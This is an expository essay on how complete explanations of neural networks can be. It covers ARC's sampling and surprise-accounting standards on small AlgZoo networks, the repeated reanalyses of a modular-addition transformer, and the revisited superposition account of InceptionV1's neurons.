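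ARC's first test of an estimate is whether it is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is p, running it on N random inputs gives an estimate with a mean squared error of

p(1 − p)/N.

If a network is right 95.3% of the time, testing it on 10,000 inputs gives an estimate of its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many inputs. To pass, a mechanistic estimate must be at least as accurate when given the same computing time as the 10,000 runs. ARC conjectures that such an estimate always exists if the method receives suitable advice about the network's structure. Because that advice could contain the answer, ARC requires the method to answer a range of questions about the network.

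### Surprise accounting

ARC's second test is harder to pass, and it supplies the definition of full understanding. It measures surprise in bits, so an event with probability q has a surprise of log₂(1/q), and a coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences the explanation depends on. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation.

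ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It has eight true-or-false inputs, which gives 256 possible combinations, and it outputs TRUE for all of them. Without an explanation, each of those outputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads. The total falls as a researcher notices more about the circuit:

| What the researcher has noticed so far | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
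|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR, which is usually true | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit match up in a regular pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 bits |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The last observation shows that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other. Joining the two halves with "or" therefore always gives true, which leaves nothing more to explain.

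The third row shows a problem with deciding week by week whether to continue. Fifteen new observations lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit, and then seven more lowered it by 84 bits. The larger drop depended on the first fifteen observations. A researcher who stopped when the score levelled off would have missed almost all of the reduction.

By ARC's definition, researchers fully understand a network when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. The example circuit has no better explanation to find, because its designer made one half at random and derived the other from it. For a trained network, people can only estimate the amount of optimisation. The total surprise also depends partly on judgement. Noticing the OR gate adds one bit only because the example allows two kinds of gate, and it would add two bits if the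 example allowed four.

### Three networks that find the second-largest number

AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC spent the longest on networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. For the list 3, 9, 5, the correct answer is the third position. These networks are recurrent, so they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Each neuron's new activation is r(z), where z is a weighted sum of the latest number and all the neurons' previous activations, and r again turns negative values into zero. After the last number, the network calculates a score for each position and answers with the highest-scoring one.

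ARC analysed three of these networks, using lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and built a better network by hand for each task.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling | Fully understood? | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Far more efficient | Yes | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient | More or less | 99.99% |
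| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate | No | 99% |

In a list of two numbers, the second largest is just the smaller one. The hand-built network for this task has two neurons, A and B, and all its weights are +1 or −1. After the first number, x, they hold

A = r(x) and B = r(−x).

The difference A − B is x, whether x is positive or negative. When the second number, y, arrives, the network uses this difference to compute

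A = r(y − x) and B = r(x − y).

The score for the first position is the new A minus the new B, which is y − x, and the score for the second position is x − y, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with messier weights. Its answer depends on whether ax is greater than by, where a and b are positive numbers that change with the pattern of active neurons. ARC had six regions of inputs to check. In four, knowing which of a and b was larger was enough. In the other two, the network is reliable only if a and b are almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048.

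ARC could deduce the error rate from that figure. If a and b were equal, the network would switch its answer exactly where x = y. Because they differ slightly, it switches along a line tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian. It errs in the two thin wedges between this line and the correct one, which together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. Random pairs of numbers fall in every direction equally often, so the network should be wrong once in 2π × 2,048 pairs, or about 13,000. The measured rate is very close to this. Estimating it as closely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

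The surprise of this explanation is about 40 bits. ARC had to check the signs of all ten weights and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1, which is 14 bits. Comparing a and b in the first four regions adds 4 bits, and finding them equal to one part in 2¹¹ in the last two regions adds 11 bits each, or 22. The rest of the calculation is nearly exact, so it adds almost no surprise. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to push a and b together to reach such a low error rate.

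ARC had essentially checked every case, which doesn't scale because each extra step multiplies the number of regions. For a longer list, the surprise of a case-by-case explanation would soon exceed the number of bits needed to write down the weights. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to reduce the number of cases. It made two estimates, which needed different amounts of computation, and was less certain that it fully understood this network.

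### What ARC found in the 432-parameter network

The third network has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. Checking cases was no longer an option, so ARC looked for small groups of neurons that depend mostly on each other. It found five neurons whose roles it could describe:

| Neuron | What it holds, approximately | Value after reading 3, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 5 |
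| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds that, or zero if it doesn't | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 1 |
| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but leaving out the second-latest number | 0 |
| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but leaving out the third-latest number | 1 |

Neurons 1, 6 and 7 together contain a lot of information. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. In the example, neurons 1 and 7 agree, so leaving out the 3 doesn't change the maximum. Leaving out the 5 does change it, so 5 is the largest. Neuron 6 is also at zero, which means the largest remaining number is the latest one, so 4 is the second largest.

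ARC doesn't consider this an explanation of the trained network, though many researchers would be happy to publish it. Most of the other 11 neurons are more densely connected and don't form neat groups. Every description in the table is approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. ARC also extended the idea into a hand-built network, which uses 22 neurons to calculate the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out and is right 99% of the time, but ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one.

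Because of these gaps, ARC couldn't adequately estimate the network's accuracy from its description. The trained network is wrong 4.7% of the time and the hand-built one about 1%, so someone who assumed they worked the same way would underestimate the trained network's error rate by nearly four-fifths. ARC generally expects matching sampling to be easier than full understanding, but would still consider it a major breakthrough on this network.

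### Attempts to meet the challenge

ARC's open challenge is to find a method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests testing a method on many copies of the network with noise added to their weights.

Two readers of ARC's post made progress in the comments. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. A simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and the time since the largest appeared accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these neurons. The reader called this far from complete by ARC's standards, because they hadn't examined most of the other neurons and it wasn't clear how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

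The second reader, Martin Keane, found that the network makes no errors when every number except the largest two is set to zero. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Switching off almost any neuron badly hurt its accuracy, so the 11 neurons that ARC hadn't explained are not redundant. Keane also found that the network encodes position as a kind of rotation, with a smaller correction that depends on which of the two largest numbers came first.

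Someone replied to ask whether this could become an estimate of the network's accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights and not just observed. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step, which turns the network into a series of simple linear calculations, but wasn't sure that this was what ARC wanted. Both readers understood a lot about the network by the standards of most interpretability research, but neither produced the number that ARC had asked for.

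The challenge still seemed to be open in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who had just come back to lead the organisation, told a commenter that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". The commenter replied that they had already done it, and posted an AI-written summary of work in a private repository. According to the summary, the accuracy calculated from the weights is 0.953019, which exactly matches the figure from sampling. This match is suspicious because sampling would need more than 100 billion runs to be reliable to six decimal places, so the two figures probably came from the same set of samples. If so, the calculation may describe the network's errors correctly, but it doesn't predict how many there are.

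ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers networks in which each layer has its own random weights, unlike a recurrent network, which repeats the same step. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, in some tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons it needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. In a trained network, however, the small deviations that the method ignores can matter, and ARC doesn't yet know how to tell which ones to track.

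ARC also launched a prize contest in 2026, but for random networks rather than AlgZoo. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced the first full round for June. That round used 32-layer networks and raised the total prize money above $150,000. A participant, jamesrahenry, reported in *Predicting a network without running* that sampling was still the best approach in that round. Depth alone seems to make the problem hard. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder, even with random weights, and the networks that find the second-largest number are both recurrent and trained.

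### Is this standard too strict?

If ARC's standard applied to everyone, almost no toy-model investigation would finish. The largest network that roughly meets it has 32 parameters, and networks in published toy-model studies are often thousands of times larger. A stopping rule that is almost never met doesn't help a researcher decide what to do next. The standard may also direct effort to the wrong place. Much of the work on the 10-parameter network went into showing that two numbers agree to one part in 2,048, and nobody would expect that result to carry over to another network.

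Meeting the standard might not give people what they want from a toy model. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible to humans, so an algorithm would read it instead. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. A researcher looking for ideas that apply to larger models might learn more from Keane's rotation than from a perfect estimate that nobody can read.

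For language models, the standard isn't fully defined. When a network's input is a list of random numbers with a known distribution, a researcher can in principle deduce everything about its accuracy. But no analysis of the weights can establish how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. One of ARC's researchers accepts, in an overview of the research agenda, that such facts have to come from data. ARC plans to learn about the world from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically, but it has spent very little time on this.

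ARC replies, in part, that a demanding standard is useful even when nobody meets it. Before ARC adopted sampling as a benchmark, it had no particular way to decide whether a method was good enough. Christiano doubts that any existing approach to mechanistic interpretability can handle the AlgZoo models either, and says that having a precise idea of what "explain" means makes it "obvious that we're not done yet". ARC has already loosened the standard once, by no longer requiring proof.

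This is a good answer for people who share ARC's goal. It shows that the standard can prevent a researcher from finishing too early, as someone might have done after identifying five neurons in the 432-parameter network, but not that it can help anyone decide when to give up. The comparison with sampling helps a little, because it measures partial understanding. Before any analysis, a researcher could estimate that a network choosing between ten positions is right 10% of the time, and could then track how much each new finding improves that estimate. But as the example with the gates shows, a measure of understanding can stay flat just before a breakthrough.

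In practice, ARC uses other rules to decide when to give up, which it applies to methods rather than individual networks. Christiano is prepared to drop any method that scales less well than training. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. According to the researcher's overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate, and continued failure to understand one would be "a huge red flag".

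Other teams can separate the two decisions in the same way. The standard determines what they may claim about a network, and a time limit determines how long they keep trying to meet the standard. If time runs out first, they can still publish what they found, as long as they don't describe the network as understood. ARC did this with the 432-parameter network.

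## A network declared understood and reopened: modular addition

In January 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm a small transformer uses for modular addition. Over the next two and a half years, researchers re-examined that network or closely related ones in at least six papers. Few toy models have been revisited so often, so this case provides an unusually good record of how well a claim to have finished held up.

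### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. A 12-hour clock uses a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues used 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Their main network had one layer, 512 neurons and more than 200,000 parameters, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

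Researchers chose modular addition to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples while failing on all others, and much later learns to get the others right too. In this network, the later improvement came after about 10,000 passes through the training data and looked sudden when judged only by the network's outputs.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

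cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

It then scores every possible answer with cos(x + y − z), where z is the angle of that answer. The score is highest when z matches the sum.

On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The identities give

cosine of the sum = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

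sine of the sum = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock. But 2 o'clock is only 30° away and scores 0.87, nearly as much as the correct answer's 1, so a little noise could change the result. The network deals with this by repeating the calculation at several frequencies and adding up the scores. At frequency 5, each hour is 150° instead of 30°, which moves neighbouring hours far apart:

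| Distance from the correct hour | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer's lead over the runner-up rises from 0.13 to 1. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

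### The evidence in 2023

Nanda and colleagues first showed that the network's weights and activity rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change. They then found that a sum of the predicted cosines at just those five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in one frequency also accounted for over 85% of the variation.

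They also tested the account by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss by 70%, as if the rest were noise. Four more networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points, used the same method with three or four frequencies each. The networks that learned the task with two layers, or with a modulus of 53 or 109, also used this method.

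This account let the team examine the network while it was still failing on new examples. They measured how well it performed with only the five frequencies, and how poorly it performed on its training examples without them. Both measures changed gradually, long before accuracy on new examples did. The network had memorised its training examples by about pass 1,400 and built most of the new mechanism by pass 9,400. It discarded the memorised solution only after that, and its accuracy on new examples rose suddenly during this last phase.

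This answered the question the team had started with. But they had not explained how the neurons multiply cosines and sines. They knew what went into the neurons and what came out, and had checked that the output matched the identities. That was enough to explain grokking, but not to support the claim that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm.

### A different design, a different algorithm

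Five months later, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of network on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the original network, and used the algorithm described above, which they named the Clock. The other had constant attention, so it always gave the two inputs equal weight. This makes multiplying the inputs harder, and the network used another method, which they called the Pizza.

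The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. On the clock face, 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1), so their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock again. These neurons can do the doubling with absolute values, which they compute easily. The algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) therefore have the same midpoint, although their sums are 8 and 10. As a result, the Pizza's scores include an extra factor, |cos((x − y)/2)|, that shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides. Using several frequencies helps here too, because inputs that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.

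When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single frequency, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores. The Clock formula, which was the wrong algorithm, still explained 75%, so a team that had agreed in advance to stop at 70% would have accepted it.

This didn't refute the original account, since networks with ordinary attention did use the Clock. It showed that the account applied to fewer networks than the first paper's checks suggested. More time on the original network would not have revealed this. The first team had varied the depth, the modulus and the amount of training data, but would have had to vary one more feature of the design. That required no new tool or unusual expertise, so this reopening is a point in favour of testing a wider range of networks.

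Only 34% of one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in clean circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the other networks to future work.

### Shuffling cards

By then, two members of the original team had already helped extend its account to networks trained on other group operations, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). One such operation combines two shuffles of five cards into a single shuffle. There are 120 possible shuffles, and the order of the two inputs matters, unlike in addition.

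Mathematicians can represent each member of a group by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks look up the matrices for the two inputs, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix of each possible answer. In modular addition, the matrices describe rotations and the method becomes the Clock. The researchers examined seven groups and two network designs, with four training runs each. Every network appeared to use the method, but the sets of matrices differed between runs, so they concluded that interpreting a single network isn't enough.

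The original researchers continued the work with help from others. According to the acknowledgements, the project grew out of a conversation at a party with Joe Benton and Sam Marks, and Marks had the core idea of the algorithm.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) then recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cards and 100 on shuffles of six. Almost every neuron tracked a coset, which here means a set such as "all shuffles that put card 1 in place 5". The neuron adds a number that depends on the first shuffle to one that depends on the second. The two cancel exactly when the combined shuffle is in the set, so an active neuron means the shuffle is not in it. With five cards and five places, there are 25 such sets, enough to identify every shuffle.

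They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from a trivial case in which the matrix is a single number. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. For example, when Chughtai and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with entries from the predicted product matrix, the loss fell by 70%. This shows that the product can be read from the neurons, but not that the network obtained it by multiplying matrices.

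Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening on the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the two contributions cancel. They wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered the model. They thanked Neel Nanda, whose work they were disputing, for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

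Their account was also incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but missed how they fit together. For the most common matrices in the five-card task, the network has learned five evenly spaced vectors, which each shuffle's matrix rearranges. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, and a complete circuit needs at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs. The patterns both teams had noticed follow from this structure.

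The new account also explains something Chughtai and colleagues couldn't: why networks often learned one set of matrices rather than another of the same size. The set learned less often needs at least ten vectors, and so 100 neurons instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues then tried to turn each account into a compact proof of accuracy. For 45 of their 100 networks, the new account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half of the networks it guaranteed nothing, and many of these turned out not to match the account when inspected. The team therefore claimed to understand only about half of the networks. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the 100, though it could still be true, since the translation into a proof may have given too low a bound. When the team repeated the earlier interventions on a network that cosets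 couldn't explain, the results pointed in the same direction as before, so the interventions had been weak evidence.

Continuing could have worked in this case, because the networks, the task and the design were the same in all three studies, and the missing structure was already in the weights. But both earlier teams thought they were done, and their tests gave them little reason to doubt it. They lacked a test that an incomplete explanation would fail. Compact proofs became available only in 2024, and Jason Gross, who helped develop them, worked on the new study. I think this episode is the best case for completeness in this history.

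### Inside the neurons

The step that the first paper left unexplained stayed unexplained for almost two years, until *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examined how the neurons do their part of the calculation. Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the first paper, also worked on this one.

They studied a Pizza network, whose neurons have to double an angle. Each neuron has a phase φ, an offset that determines which inputs it responds to most. They noticed that the neuron's effect on the output has almost exactly twice that phase, and that the neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The sum over all neurons at one frequency is therefore close to an integral, in the way that many thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Writing s for the sum of the two input angles and z for the angle of a possible answer, the integral is

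∫ r(cos(s/2 + φ)) cos(z + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(s − z),

taken over a full circle, where r again turns negative values into zero. The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs, apart from the factor for opposite inputs. Each neuron supplies one rectangle.

Yip and colleagues bounded the error of this approximation from the weights alone, without running the neurons on every pair of inputs. They found the same pattern in another 150 networks. They also explained why the scores of Pizza networks resemble the Clock's more closely than they should. The networks use extra waves at twice each main frequency, which compensate when the inputs are nearly opposite.

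One member of the original team later returned to the problem, which shows that the team could have tried this in 2023. But the 2024 analysis depended on compact proofs and on the Pizza algorithm, which others had discovered. It also covers only networks with constant attention. The original network's attention varied with the input, so the analysis doesn't directly complete the first paper's account.

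### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by using each of its remainders to narrow down the possibilities. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

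A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split up like this, but a neuron that follows a wave is active only for numbers near the wave's peaks, which approximates such a split. Neurons at each frequency narrow the answer down to a different group of numbers, and only the correct answer lies in every group. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, on both prime and composite moduli, and report that this description fits them all.

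The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. When the modulus is 113, four frequencies chosen at random have at least an even chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. In the first paper, networks of the same design used three to five.

Finding this required comparing designs that several teams had analysed separately, so studying the original network for longer would not have revealed it. How much it explains is also open to question, since a more abstract description fits more networks partly by leaving out details of each one. When Zhong and colleagues cut their networks down to one frequency, the Pizza network failed on inputs at certain distances from each other, while the Clock network did not. Predicting a network's mistakes therefore still requires knowing which version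 it uses.

Researchers were still studying modular addition in 2026, mostly to ask how networks learn it. *A Toy Model of Universality* had suggested that a network's random starting weights might reveal which features it will learn. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the starting weights determine which frequencies a two-layer network learns. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network built from waves with random phases almost certainly adds correctly if it is wide enough, and *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) introduces a measure of how much of a network's internal activity depends only on the sum. Other papers change the task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) looks for the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates a picture of the answer, and *The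 Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) moves from addition to multiplication.

### What the returns were worth

On one reading, this is how reliable knowledge accumulates. The central claim from 2023, that these networks add numbers as angles at a handful of frequencies, has held up each time researchers have reopened the question. They can now recognise the circuit in other models. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a model trained on a more complicated arithmetic task, in which one neuron's activity almost perfectly matches the pattern known from modular addition. The work on grokking also led to predictions. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. The theory predicted two new effects, including one in which a network loses its ability to generalise, and experiments confirmed both.

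Reopening the networks also tested the methods used to explain them. Several teams had explained the same networks in incompatible ways, so later researchers could check which kinds of evidence would have distinguished the explanations. High scores for variance explained did not, and neither did several interventions. Compact proofs did somewhat better. This comparison is probably the most useful result of the whole series, because researchers use the same kinds of evidence on much larger models, where wrong explanations are far harder to detect.

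On the other reading, each return taught researchers more about modular addition and less about anything else. Nanda and colleagues warned from the start that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures applied only to small networks on one task. Almost four years later, Barez and colleagues still name grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. None of the six reopenings tested its explanation on a large language model.

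Chughtai and colleagues had written that if networks trained on similar tasks don't converge on similar solutions, the field should shift towards automated methods that work directly on the models people care about. Their own result was mixed, since the networks all used one family of solutions but the details differed in each. So there was already a reasonable case for moving on in February 2023, although doing so would have meant missing the lessons about evidence.

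Four of the six reopenings, including all those that disputed an earlier conclusion, came from teams that shared no members with the original team. With so few cases this could be chance, but it is a reason to make the work easy for others to continue, as the original team did by publishing its code and saved copies of the network.

This history shouldn't be treated as typical. The network became famous because people could explain it. It has about 500 times as many parameters as ARC's 432-parameter network, but researchers explained it much sooner, though to a looser standard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the appeal of modular addition to its mathematics, which lets a few waves describe the whole table of answers. Stander and colleagues think the toy models that people have successfully explained mostly had tasks with a clear underlying structure for the network to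 find. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) adds that this line of work has mostly studied operations that can be undone, as subtraction undoes addition; multiplication with a composite modulus often can't be undone.

A researcher therefore can't use modular addition to estimate how often a toy model will be worth this much effort, because the networks that nobody could explain don't have six follow-up papers. This selection also makes it more worrying that two published accounts of the card-shuffling networks turned out to be incomplete, even though these were small networks doing textbook mathematics and several teams checked them. Explanations of less convenient networks, which nobody has rechecked, are probably no more complete.

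## A network left unfinished and reopened: InceptionV1 and superposition

Researchers kept returning to modular addition because the first explanation was good enough to argue about. The opposite happened with InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google published in 2014. Researchers explained its early layers but got stuck in the late ones, and they adopted superposition as the explanation for why. Most of the field then stopped trying to read neurons one at a time. In October 2026, one of the people who had found the best-known evidence for superposition announced that he had misread that evidence.

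InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds. It has several million parameters, far more than the toy models discussed so far, but researchers studied it for the same reason. From about 2018 to 2021, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others tried to reverse engineer it in a series of studies called the Circuits project. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls this work the original project of mechanistic interpretability.

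### What the Circuits project could and couldn't read

The team's main tool was feature visualisation. A program starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. The picture suggests what the neuron detects, and the researchers can check this against real photographs and the weights connecting the neuron to earlier ones.

This worked well in the first five layers. The team sorted about a thousand neurons there into families, such as detectors for lines, colour contrasts and curves. Each curve detector responds to curves at a particular angle. They worked out how the network builds these detectors from earlier ones that respond to short lines, and then set the weights of an artificial version by hand. This part of the investigation was nearly finished.

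The pictures became harder to interpret deeper in the network. Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to understand. The most famous problem case was neuron 55 in layer 4e. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay that introduced this research to a wider audience, quotes the original description of the neuron as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

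The car-to-dog circuit, which Olah and Cammarata found in 2019, suggested that the network mixed concepts systematically, whereas a single odd neuron could have been an accident of training. One layer had a neuron that clearly detected cars, and the next layer seemed to spread the car signal across several neurons that otherwise looked like dog detectors. Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues published the circuit in *Zoom In* (2020) and named the phenomenon superposition.

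"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggested that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons. If there were six dog neurons, for example, a car might activate the first, third and fourth. If real dogs rarely produced that combination, a later neuron could use it to detect cars, and the network would need one fewer neuron.

If networks work like this, reading individual neurons is almost pointless. A network short of space could combine unrelated concepts in many nearly equally good ways, so learning that cats and cars share a neuron would reveal very little. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* says the field responded in two ways, by extracting the hidden features from a finished network and by designing networks that are less prone to superposition. Sparse autoencoders became the main tool for extracting features, though Google DeepMind's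 team later cut back its work on them.

### Storing two features in one number

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks do learn to store features in this way. Its toy networks receive a list of numbers, each standing for one feature of an imaginary input. They have to compress the list into fewer numbers and then restore it. If x is the list, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, the network computes

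h = Wx, and then r(Wᵀh + b),

where Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and r again turns negative values into zero. Training reduces the difference between the restored list and the original.

The smallest case is easy to work out by hand. Take two features, x₁ and x₂, and a single number h to store them in. Each feature is present with probability p. If it is present, its value is random between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is 0. The network could use h for the first feature alone and always guess the average value of the second. The expected squared error would then be

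p/3 − p²/4.

The network could instead store both features with opposite signs, h = x₁ − x₂, and restore them as r(h) and r(−h). This works perfectly when only one feature is present. For example, 0.8 and 0 give h = 0.8, which the network restores as 0.8 and 0. When both are present, they interfere. For example, 0.8 and 0.3 give h = 0.5, which the network restores as 0.5 and 0, so both values are wrong by 0.3. The expected error of this arrangement is p²/3.

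| Chance that each feature is present | Error when storing one feature | Error when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Storing both features is the better of these two arrangements whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. For very rare features, it removes about 99% of the error. The larger toy networks show similar sudden switches from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition. The stored features also form regular geometric shapes. For instance, five equally important, rare features in two dimensions point to the corners of a pentagon.

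This is about as clear as toy-model results get. It shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, and when to expect it. But the researchers chose the list of features and generated most of them independently, so any two of these that shared a number were unrelated by design. Nobody has such a list for InceptionV1. Someone looking at neuron 55 needs to know whether "cat face" and "front of a car" are two unrelated features or two examples of one feature, and the toy model can't show which.

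Victor Lecomte and his co-authors describe another reason, besides a shortage of space, that a neuron can respond to several things. In what they call incidental polysemanticity, a neuron can end up with unrelated features by accident during training, even if the network has enough neurons to keep them apart.

Two 2023 studies that Cammarata cites gave separate evidence that neurons in language models were hard to interpret. In one, Anthropic had neurons from a small language model rated from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the other, a project that Cammarata himself started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. So researchers who gave up on neurons had more evidence than InceptionV1 and a toy model, although low scores like these can also mean that the tools were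 poor.

### The same neurons, read again

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He calls it an informal essay and a working hypothesis. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's messy late layers. In his view, the old architecture made it hard for those layers to learn well, and weak tools made them look even messier than they were.

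The essay now describes neuron 55 as detecting a V shape, and *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) summarises this account in detail in Chinese. The neuron responds to pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V of water sprayed by a fireboat, as well as to cats and cars. Round objects such as balls and wheels suppress it. Cammarata's team changed the visualisation program so that its images had to activate the network along the same path as real photographs. They also looked at what suppressed the neuron most, which earlier researchers had largely neglected. A V shape covers more cases than the original description, though it explains cat legs less obviously than cat faces.

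The team reached a similar conclusion about the car-to-dog circuit. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. The training data contained far more dogs than cars, so a program searching for the strongest response kept drifting towards pictures of dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination in which the network had supposedly stored the car. The car-to-dog circuit was the only one of its kind that *Zoom In* showed or that he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

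He also trained an improved version of the network, with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. He calls this the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had broader neurons. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has a neuron for each.

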